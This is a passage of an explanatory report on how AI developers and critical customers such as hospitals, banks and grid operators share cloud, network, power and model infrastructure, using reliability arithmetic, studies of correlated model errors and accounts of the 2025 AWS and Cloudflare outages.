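# Shared infrastructure between AI developers and the critical systems of their customers

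## What AI developers and their critical customers share

Hospitals, banks, grid operators, ministries and armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence that they neither built nor run. A small number of AI developers, also called labs, train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of their customers are critical customers, meaning organisations whose interruption would endanger lives, public order, the economy or defence. Students, shops and game studios buy most of the same services, which run in the same buildings and often use the same version of the same model.

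Organisations have good reasons to share infrastructure. A large cloud company can afford more spare equipment and better security staff than a hospital can. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body through which central banks and finance ministries coordinate, wrote in October 2025 that well-resourced outside suppliers can make banks more resilient. But one fault, intrusion or decision at a shared point can affect many organisations on the same day.

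### The parties

Besides the developer and the customer, three parties usually matter. The host is the cloud company or data-centre operator whose machines run the model, and it is often not the developer. An integrator builds the model into a product that people at the customer use. A regulator supervises the customer and, much more rarely, the customer's suppliers. In Britain the law now lets the Treasury name "critical third parties", suppliers that come under public supervision because many regulated firms depend on them.

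One company can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to trace the roles of thousands of organisations and the links between them. Google trains models, rents out computers and sells finished applications. OpenAI distributes its models through Google's cloud, although the two compete. IBM acts as an integrator when it builds OpenAI's models into the platform its consultants use for clients.

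### One request, there and back

Suppose an engineer at a regional grid operator asks an AI assistant which power lines need inspection before a storm. The engineer first signs in through a service that checks a password and a phone code. This service usually belongs to a large software or cloud company that does the same for thousands of other organisations. An integrator wrote the assistant, and the integrator's technicians hold administrator accounts to maintain the product for all their clients. The assistant sends off the question with the operator's maintenance records attached.

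As the request goes out, a directory service translates the name of the developer's service into a numerical address, telecom carriers move the data, and a specialised filtering company may screen the traffic for attacks. This equipment handles a request from a control room the same way as a student's homework question. At the developer's entrance, a gateway program checks the key that identifies the paying account, which may well belong to the integrator rather than the grid operator, and forwards the request to a data centre with free capacity.

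There the request reaches a rack of specialised chips. The software that runs them commonly processes many customers' requests in one batch, because the chips are expensive and this keeps them busy. The building draws its electricity from a local grid, possibly the engineer's own. The chips hold a copy of the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that the developer fixed during training. Every customer on that version of the model shares the same weights and any flaws in them. Automatic filters may check the question and the answer for signs of misuse, and both may go into a log that the developer's staff can open. The answer then travels back through the same gateway, networks and assistant. The engineer reads it or, in newer products, the assistant files the inspection orders itself.

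The engineer's request passes through every shared layer: data centres and their chips, networks and login services, electricity, the model, and monitoring. The FSB instead divides the supply chain by market, into chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and applications. That division suits questions about who can dictate prices, but for questions about failure it leaves out layers such as login services and electricity. Losing a chip manufacturer limits how much capacity the industry can add next year, while losing the login service or the power feed stops the engineer's answer within seconds.

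Three terms describe what can go wrong along such a path. A coupling is a connection through which the failure or action of one system changes the state of another. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several components that people counted on to fail independently, as when a hospital's main AI assistant and its backup both fail because their shared host fails. Inadvertent escalation occurs when people's actions worsen a conflict in ways they did not intend or expect. An example would be a military command that mistakes a software fault for the start of an attack and responds to it.

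### Three forms of supply

The grid operator in the example used a hosted model, which the developer or a host runs and the customer reaches over a network. This is the usual arrangement. The FSB notes that closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, may tie users to the seller's infrastructure.

The second form is a dedicated region, in which a cloud company sets aside data centres for public bodies or one regulated sector, with separate accounts and entrances and vetted staff. Amazon's GovCloud, for United States agencies and their contractors, is an example. Many organisations still share the machines, but the group is smaller and more carefully chosen.

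In the third form, the customer runs a copy of the model inside its own closed network. The easiest way to get a copy is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. The FSB points out that small open-weight models need far less computing power. Some developers also license closed models for installation on a customer's premises. Either way, the customer pays for its own chips and specialists, and often settles for a less capable model.

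| Layer | Hosted model | Dedicated region | Customer-held model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | Shared with all the host's customers | Shared within the admitted group | The customer's own |
| Networks and login | Largely shared | Separate accounts and entrances, usually on the host's common software | Inside the closed network |
| Electricity | The host's sites | The host's sites | The customer's site |
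| The model | Same weights as other users of that version | Usually the same weights, sometimes an older version | Same weights as every other holder, until the customer alters them |
| Monitoring | Developer and host | Host, with the developer's access set by contract | The customer |

The fourth row is nearly the same in every column. A ministry that runs a model in-house relies on almost no shared machines, but its copy still makes the same mistakes as every other copy of the same file. Running the model in-house does prevent anyone outside from suddenly replacing the weights.

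### How much depends on these systems

British finance has the best figures. The third joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, was published in November 2024 as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). It found that 75% of firms were using AI and that foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, made up 17% of uses. The fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. According to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 86% of 196 firms use AI, and generative AI, which writes text or code or makes images, accounts for 56% of the systems they reported.

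Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the mix of respondents and the questions changed between editions, that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 full responses, and that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector. The choice of respondents clearly matters. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a government survey from early 2025 that put adoption at 21% among financial and real-estate firms, against 16% across the economy. Large firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of small ones, and the Bank and the FCA get many of their responses from large firms. In the 2026 survey, ten respondents accounted for 62% of the systems that firms rated highly material, meaning most important to the business.

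Adoption is a weak measure of dependence, since a bank whose staff draft e-mails with a chatbot counts as an adopter. The figures on suppliers are more informative. Outside companies provided 17% of AI uses in the 2022 survey, a third in 2024 and 39% of systems in 2026, including 53% of the highly material ones. The three largest model suppliers accounted for 18% of the suppliers that firms named in 2022, 44% in 2024 and 54% of the relationships that firms reported in 2026. For cloud computing, the top three account for 79%. Shares of relationships do not directly measure how much work passes through each, but the trend towards a few suppliers is clear. A month after the survey, the Bank said that financial institutions should avoid relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, Reuters).

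Firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and low in substitutability, which is how quickly and fully a customer can replace a supplier or component that fails. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of who has a stake in AI supply chains, gives one reason why substitutability can be low. Developers tune their applications to the quirks of a particular model, so moving to another costs money and time. A customer that cannot replace a failed AI component needs a fallback, a way to keep the service running without it, perhaps at lower quality. For now, many British firms can fall back on people, who still make the decisions. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% have deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy.

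Outside finance, the evidence is thinner. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) reports that more than 90% of federal workers use AI or plan to. Because that figure includes planned use and doesn't measure which government functions would stop without AI, it is better evidence of how widely AI is being adopted than of how much the government depends on it. The direction of policy is clearer. According to the same report, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to bring AI into their daily operations.

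Armed forces buy from the same commercial suppliers. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, writes that commercial cloud services underpin military AI systems and that militaries increasingly build commercial language models into intelligence analysis, command and targeting. By then, the Pentagon and Anthropic had already had a public dispute over such a relationship.

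Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to managing the American grid, which AI in turn needs for its power. They also say that better diagnosis of disease is among the benefits already visible. Both are qualitative judgements from a year of research, and the second shows that medicine uses AI, but not that any hospital would stop without it. They also compare the consequences of failure. A model that fails at a bank may send a customer a needless fraud alert, whereas a failed AI control system at a utility could cut off power or water. A modest adoption rate in energy could therefore matter more than an 86% rate in finance.

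### Why no party sees the whole

Each party on the engineer's path keeps records only of its own dealings. The grid operator has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator knows which developer it buys from. The developer sees an account in the integrator's name and may not know that a control room uses it. The host knows how many chips the developer rents but little about whose work runs on them. Each contract binds only two parties, so a duty to warn the next party extends down the whole chain only if every contract includes it.

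The FSB uses the term "nth-party" for a company in a supplier's own supply chain that helps to deliver the service to the final customer. Many banks depend in this way on the chip makers that supply their cloud providers. Cen and colleagues found a documented case of a longer chain, in which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud. A firm can also come to depend on AI without buying any. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a lawyers' note on guidance that the FCA issued in October, advises firms to map their exposure through service providers that rely on AI tools. Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) adds that a project team may build a model into a workflow without anyone recording it in the firm's register of dependencies.

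A direct contract helps less than one might expect. In the 2026 survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for outside systems. For highly material outside systems, 81% relied on the seller's assurances and the contract. Shelby explains that part of the difficulty is that customers cannot inspect a model they reach through an external interface, and the version they are using may change without notice. Customers can examine an open-weight model, but, as the FSB observes, there is often no formal contract, so nobody has a duty to report a defect.

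Regulators can question many firms at once, but their data on AI is incomplete. When the FSB asked its member authorities about this, fewer than half collected data on AI every year, none did so more often, and their surveys generally left out AI suppliers. Firms also differ in how they report a bought model that they have modified, with some calling it third-party and others internally developed. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that the US AI sector has no official status as critical infrastructure, and hence no programme for mapping its assets or sharing information about threats.

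Cen and colleagues have made the most ambitious attempt so far to map these relationships from the outside. They started with 36 model providers, ran automated searches for each month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. This produced about 9,700 organisations. Removing rarely mentioned organisations and unclear links left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, with a link counted once for each month in which the documents mention it. A hand check of 50 extracted relationships fully confirmed 45. Four of the others had sources that could no longer be checked, and one described a settled deal as a proposal. So most links on the map are real. However, the map lacks private deals, most sources in languages other than English, and detail on organisations only distantly connected to the big model companies, including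 many hospitals and utilities.

Even this partial map shows connections that matter to a cautious buyer. Scale AI, which prepares training data, has worked for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Google's cloud hosts OpenAI's models as well as Google's own. A bank that signs with two rival developers so that one can back up the other may still depend on one data supplier and one host for both models, and neither contract has to disclose this.

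## Why backups that share a part fail together

The protection a second developer gives depends on what it shares with the first, and simple arithmetic shows that even a small shared part can greatly reduce it.

### The arithmetic of shared parts

Components are in series when a service needs all of them at once. Suppose a hospital's assistant needs a model that is available 99.5% of the time, a cloud region (a cluster of one host's data centres) at 99.9% and a login service at 99.9%. If the three fail independently, all of them are available 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.3%, of the time. The other 0.7% is about 61 hours of downtime a year. The model accounts for about 44 of those hours, and the region and the login service for nearly nine each.

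Components are in parallel when the system needs only one of them to work. Suppose the hospital buys a second model from another developer, also available 99.5% of the time. Let q be the probability that a given model is down at a random moment, here 0.005. If the two models' outages are independent, both are down with probability q × q, which amounts to about 13 minutes a year, compared with 44 hours for one model.

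The weak point is the assumption that the outages have nothing to do with each other. Reliability engineers relax it with the beta-factor model, which adds one number, b. This is the share of each component's failures that are common-cause failures and so take down the other component too. The remaining share, 1 − b, strikes each component separately. The probability that both are down is then

P(both fail) = ((1 − b)q)² + bq

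The squared term is the chance that two separate faults overlap, and bq is the chance of a shared fault. Because q is small, squaring it makes it tiny, while bq is not squared.

| Share of failures with a common cause (b) | Time per year with both models down |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes |
| 0.01 | 39 minutes |
| 0.05 | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 0.1 | 4 hours 33 minutes |
| 1 | 44 hours |

If only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, both models are down at the same time for three times as long as they would be if their failures were independent. If one in ten does, they are down together for about 20 times as long. In that case, adding a third model would save the hospital only 11 minutes of outage a year if the common cause takes down all three. Moving one of the two existing models off the shared part could save hours.

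When the shared part is visible, it belongs in the calculation as a component in series. If both of the hospital's models run in the same region behind the same login service, the region and the login service alone cause 17.5 hours of downtime a year. Adding models from more developers to the same setup will not bring the total below that.

A hospital usually can't see b, and a short record of good service doesn't reveal it. Suppose each model's 44 hours of downtime a year come as ten outages. The hospital should then expect one shared outage a year if b is 0.1, and one every ten years if b is 0.01. The probability of a year without a shared outage is about 37% if b is 0.1 and 90% if b is 0.01, so one such year is only weak evidence for the lower value. By the time the record is long enough, the developers have probably changed hosts and model versions. Inspecting the design works better,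 but contracts often don't disclose the shared part, and even careful owners miss it. The US military did until 1961, when supposedly separate warning lines went dead together because they ran through one relay station.

### Networks that need each other

In the beta-factor model, a common cause makes all the redundant components fail at once. Failures can also spread back and forth between systems that depend on each other. For example, data centres depend on the grid, and grid operators are coming to depend on software that runs in data centres.

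*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple model of a network of power stations and a network of computers. Each computer draws power from one station, and each station takes its instructions from one computer. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest connected piece of its own network. When some stations are removed at random, their computers stop, which breaks the computer network into pieces. Computers outside the largest piece also stop, and so do the stations they control. This splits the power network further, and the process repeats until nothing more fails.

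For networks with random links, the result depends on the average number of links per node, k. A single network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive, while two coupled networks need more than 2.4554/k to survive. With four links per node, a single network breaks up after losing 75% of its nodes, and the coupled pair breaks up after losing about 39%. That 39% loss would leave a single network with more than half of its original nodes still connected.

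The coupled pair also collapses more abruptly than a single network. In a single network, the main cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as the damage grows. In the coupled pair, about 31% of the nodes still work when the damage is just below the threshold, and almost none work when it is just above. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of the field, describes the same contrast between continuous and abrupt transitions. An operator who judged a coupled system's health by the share of nodes still running would therefore get little warning of a collapse.

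The 39% figure describes a simplified model and is not a forecast for a real grid. The model assumes very large networks, random links, random failures, strict one-to-one dependence in both directions, and no repair. It also leaves out batteries, diesel generators and operators who can run a substation by hand. Some of its simplifications understate the risk, though. Networks with a few heavily connected hubs normally survive random losses well, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that coupling reverses this advantage, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

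Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later showed that weakening the coupling between networks turns the abrupt collapse back into a gradual one, a result that *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites. This is a theoretical argument for fallbacks. A hospital that can work on paper for a day, or a control room that can do without its assistant, is a node that keeps working when its partner fails. In theory, enough such nodes make the whole system fail gradually instead of abruptly.

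### Tight coupling and its critics

These models assume that someone has mapped the dependencies, but the sociologist Charles Perrow was interested in systems where nobody has. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, describes two properties of systems. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways that the operators did not plan and cannot readily see. It has tight coupling when one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are easy to follow. Perrow argued that a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it, and that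 extra safety devices can make things worse by adding interactions of their own.

This could apply to AI services. A grid engineer who reads an assistant's list of lines to inspect has more slack than one whose assistant files the orders itself. Redundancy can also couple two developers that share no equipment. If thousands of organisations have programs that switch to the same second developer the moment the first one fails, the sudden load could bring the second one down.

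Perrow's theory is hard to test, as critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins have pointed out. Perrow offered no scale for measuring complexity or coupling, so analysts can decide how complex a system was after it has had an accident. A plant that runs safely for 40 years does not refute the theory either, because the theory gives no accident rate. Perrow's own chart placed power grids among the systems with simple, linear interactions, whereas network researchers now use them as the standard example of hidden interdependence. Buyers should still ask about both properties, in particular how much time people would have to step in, but the answers will not give them a probability of failure.

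### Two developers, one wrong answer

A model can be running and still give wrong answers. A second model helps with that only if it errs on different questions, so a pair of models needs one value of b for outages and another for mistakes. Models from two developers with separate hosts may share few outages but many mistakes. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) make a related distinction between the failure of one widely used model and failures that several models share, for instance because they learned from similar data.

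In the 1980s some software engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 with 27 programmers at two universities, who each wrote a program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. They ran 48 programs, written with different agents, models and programming languages, on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometric error of computing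 the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible trios. But much of that reduction came from outvoting a few very bad programs. Voting does not help on inputs where two members of a trio make the same error, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

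*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of models' answers to questions. It measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. Restricting the count to errors matters because two good models will agree most of the time by both being right. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the pairs agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

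Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Kim and colleagues also found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer, which a buyer going by company names would have counted as coming from two suppliers, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. They knew of no public statement linking the two models.

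They also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently, the share would have been about 0.3%.

Averaging n estimates whose errors have an average correlation r reduces the random error only as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates would. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By this formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, so three people count as about two. Spiro used GPT-4o and models of its generation, which their developers have since replaced, but newer work also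 finds correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 answers count as about 1.65 independent ones.

It is not settled why rival developers' models make similar errors. Spiro suggests that the models learn from largely the same public internet, that training on human feedback pushes them towards similar habits, and that their designs are similar, but the study could not separate these causes.

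Voting, then, has a floor. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. Errors correlated at about 0.6 between openly available models of different families, and at close to 1 between repeated runs of one model, so asking the same model three times bought almost nothing. They also derived what remains when the committee grows without limit. If each member is right with probability p and the errors have correlation r, a majority of infinitely many members is still wrong with probability

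Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √r)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. For members that are right 80% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, this gives about 14%. One model alone would be wrong 20% of the time. With independent errors, the committee's figure would fall to zero. The formula assumes identical members, which real committees don't have, but real ones can do worse than it suggests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time.

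The evidence conflicts on whether models will share fewer failures as they improve. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and found that the stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. Nogueira and colleagues measured failed tests of code, while Kim and colleagues measured matching wrong options, so both could be right. Nogueira and colleagues do agree that using a second developer helps. Voting among programs from different models captured 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with less than 30% for programs from one model. But failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, where a customer would most want a second opinion.

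A customer that runs a critical system on models from two developers therefore has a real backup against outages, if the hosts and networks are separate, but a much weaker check on answers. The check is weaker still if one model grades the other's work, since Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Before paying for a second model, the customer can measure on its own tasks how often the two models make the same mistakes, though it usually can't measure the overlap in outages in advance.

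### A formal model of a shared provider

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes mathematically how a shared AI model affects a whole sector. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in their own names. They consider a fleet of AI agents, spread over many institutions and built on one model. Each agent's loss has two parts. One comes from its own errors and averages μ. The other is a loss of M from a common shock, which hits all the agents at once with probability s. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

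As the fleet grows, the agents' own errors average out, but the shock does not. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if the probability of the shock, s, is at most 5%, the expected shortfall of the average loss (its mean over the worst 5% of cases) settles at a floor of Ms/0.05 + μ, where M is the cost of the shock and μ is the mean loss from the agents' own errors. In their example, M is 1, s is 3% and μ is 0.15. The shock strikes in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the floor is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, while the mean loss over all cases is only 0.18. Without the shock, the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

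Contagion also has a proven threshold. If a compromised agent infects fewer than one other agent on average, the outbreak stays small. Above one, it can reach a large part of the fleet, about 80% if each agent infects two others. Splitting the fleet into four isolated segments would cap that at 20% if the outbreak starts in only one segment, but an attacker who gets into all four removes the benefit.

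Agents that run on different models can still fail together if they defer to one another more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee call this increase in deference a conjecture, and in the herding experiment they cite, AI agents copied each other less than finance professionals did.

All the numbers in the monograph are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee did not calibrate them to any real deployment or market, which they name as the main open problem. The proofs also assume that a common shock exists, and it follows almost directly from this assumption that the shock does not average out. For real models, the probability s is as hard to know as the hospital's b. The theorems do establish which remedies could work if the shock exists. Reducing the share of agents exposed to the shock can lower the floor, but adding more agents on the same model cannot. When harm is irreversible, catching it afterwards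 doesn't lower the floor, so the only other remedy in the basic model is to take away the agents' ability to cause it.

Insurers face the same problem in their own portfolios, because their business depends on losses not arriving all at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. It recommends that insurers offer far more cover for AI agents but, for now, exclude losses caused by a model provider's failure.

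## How outages spread through shared cloud, networks and power

Common-cause failures are hard to predict, but the companies responsible for two large ones in autumn 2025 published detailed accounts that make them easy to trace. In October, an error at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. In November, Cloudflare, which screens and speeds up traffic for other companies' websites, failed to deliver most of that traffic for about three hours.

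### Amazon Web Services, 19–20 October 2025

The AWS outage began in the domain name system, the directory service that the grid engineer's request also relied on. DynamoDB, a database that AWS sells to customers and uses to run many of its own services, has a main name in each region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two programs maintain the entry for that name. The planner regularly draws up new lists of addresses, and the enactor installs them. AWS ran three copies of the enactor in separate locations so that the work would continue if one failed.

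Late on 19 October, Pacific time, one copy of the enactor in the Northern Virginia region fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the installed one, but by the time it reached the database's name, another copy had installed a much newer list. The slow copy overwrote that list with its old one. The fast copy, which was clearing away outdated lists, then deleted the one now in use. At 11:48 pm the database's name stopped pointing to any address, and the deletion left the system in a state that no enactor could repair. Perrow had warned that safety devices add interactions of their own, and this is a clear example, since a single enactor would have had no other copy to collide with.

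Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the entry by 2:25 am, but the outage continued until 2:20 pm because the recovery caused new failures. AWS can start a virtual machine only on a physical server for which a management program holds a current "lease". The program renews each lease every few minutes using DynamoDB. Leases had been expiring all night, and when DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them across the whole region. The work took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, and engineers eventually cut the incoming work and restarted the program's machines. All the leases were back by 5:28 am.

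The program that gives new machines their network settings then also developed a backlog, so new machines started without working connections. An automatic checker tested some of them, got inconsistent results and took healthy equipment out of service. This continued until engineers switched off part of the automation at 9:36 am.

Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout. But AWS's call-centre product failed for much of the night and morning, and callers heard busy tones or silence. Many customers could not sign in to the AWS control panel until 1:25 am. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide could not use ordinary user accounts to run queries in Redshift, a data-analysis service, because it looked up those accounts in Virginia. The support centre moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account system then blocked legitimate customers from opening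 support cases.

AWS does not name the affected customers. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat. Particle.news' *AWS Explains 14-Hour US‑East‑1 Outage* adds the messaging service Signal and counts about 141 affected AWS services. The chief executive of the AI search service Perplexity publicly blamed AWS for the service's failure that morning. The error in Virginia also affected Britain, where newspapers reported problems at the banks Lloyds and Halifax and on the tax authority's website. AWS gives times for its own services, but it is less clear how long each customer was affected.

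### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare scores how likely each visitor to its customers' sites is to be an automated program. The scoring model relies on a file of traits to look for, which Cloudflare regenerated every five minutes and sent to its whole network so that it could react quickly to new bots. Cloudflare (2025) traced an outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC, which made the query that builds the file return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 in the software that read it. The software crashed, and from about 11:20 visitors saw error pages.

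Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute run produced either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time, which led some of the team to think that an attacker was hitting both. Cloudflare was not confident of the real trigger until 13:37, more than two hours after the first errors. Engineers then installed an older version of the file, and traffic was mostly normal by 14:30 and fully normal by 17:06.

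Login failures made the outage worse. The login page of Cloudflare's control panel used the company's own test for human visitors, so most customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings. Cloudflare Access, which checks employees' identity before they open internal applications, blocked most employees even when the applications worked. After the repair, a backlog of logins and repeated attempts overloaded the control panel for another 50 minutes.

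Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which did not crash. It gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots also blocked real people.

BestHub, a technical news site, names ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity among the services that failed in the Cloudflare outage. An organisation that had contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but none with Cloudflare, could have lost access to both AI services. Outside AI, New Jersey's public transport agency warned passengers that its website might be unavailable. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) found that the network connections still worked and that the errors came from Cloudflare's servers, so a second internet line would not have helped.

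Cloudflare now releases such changes in stages instead of to its whole network at once, and reverses them automatically if errors rise. Staged releases are slower, and Cloudflare had been updating the file every five minutes for the sake of speed. The faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers in July 2024 had also gone out worldwide within a short time.

### The usual routes

In a name-lookup failure, every machine can be working and still be unreachable. Computers store recent lookup results for a while, which delays recovery. AWS's customers reconnected only as their stored results expired, over the 15 minutes after the repair.

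When a login service fails, people can't log in to systems that otherwise work, and those who would repair these systems can be locked out too. People who have already logged in are often unaffected until their sessions expire, so the damage grows over time.

Central control software starts, stops and configures servers. When it fails, the servers already running usually keep working. A hospital whose emergency plan is to start new servers therefore depends on software that may have failed in the same emergency. Keeping spare servers running avoids this, but the hospital pays for them every day.

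Retry storms happen when programs repeat failed requests. Suppose a hospital's app, the integrator's service behind it and the developer's gateway each make up to four attempts. One click can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the model when it is least able to answer them. Programs can limit this by waiting longer after each failure and stopping retries early. After its outage, AWS promised to limit incoming work based on queue length.

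When one AI developer has an outage, customers who switch to a rival can also overload the rival. Suppose one developer serves 60 requests a second, and another serves 40 and can handle at most 50. If the first fails and more than a sixth of its requests move to the second, the second is overloaded. The evidence for this route is much weaker than for the others and rests largely on conjecture about one morning in September 2026.

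### The outage record of AI services

AI companies publish their own availability figures. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Claude's programming interface, which businesses use to build the model into their own software, was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April 2026, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. The institute calls this level of availability substandard for business software. In September, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gave 90-day figures of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for the claude.ai website, or about 8 and 13 hours of disruption. Because the products and periods differ, these figures do not show whether Claude's availability improved.

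Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes a study by Ookla, the company that runs Downdetector, a site where people report problems with internet services. The study covered 3.72 million American reports from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted "high-signal disruption days", on which a service received more than ten times its own median daily number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

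The rise does not mean that AI services became eight times less reliable. Ookla compared each day with the median for the whole period, and Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025. Those quiet months make up about 195 of the study's 471 days, which pulls the median down to about the lowest sixth of the days after July. A service that gained users would pass a threshold based on that median more often, even if its failure rate stayed the same. The measure also favours ChatGPT, whose normal volume of reports is high. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in early 2026, but it had four of the five days with the most reports in the study, including one with about 68,000. Its median had fallen by April 2026, which is better evidence of improvement.

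User reports also do not measure how long a service was down, as nocode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year* notes. They come mainly from people using websites and apps, whereas critical customers often use the programming interface. On 2 March 2026 Claude's consumer apps failed under what Anthropic called "unprecedented demand", and Downdetector received nearly 2,000 reports at the peak. According to Carrier Management (2026), businesses that had built Claude into their own systems were unaffected. A failure of the programming interface while the website still worked would matter more to a bank, but might produce few reports.

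Ookla analyst Luke Kehoe, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), argues that AI is "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone", because customers take on the cloud company's risks as well as the developer's. Whatever the true number of disruption days, this fits the arithmetic of components in series, where the whole system fails if any one component does.

### The overlapping failures of 3 September 2026

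On 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT failed within about 80 minutes of each other, according to company statements and status pages reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
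| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | Outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

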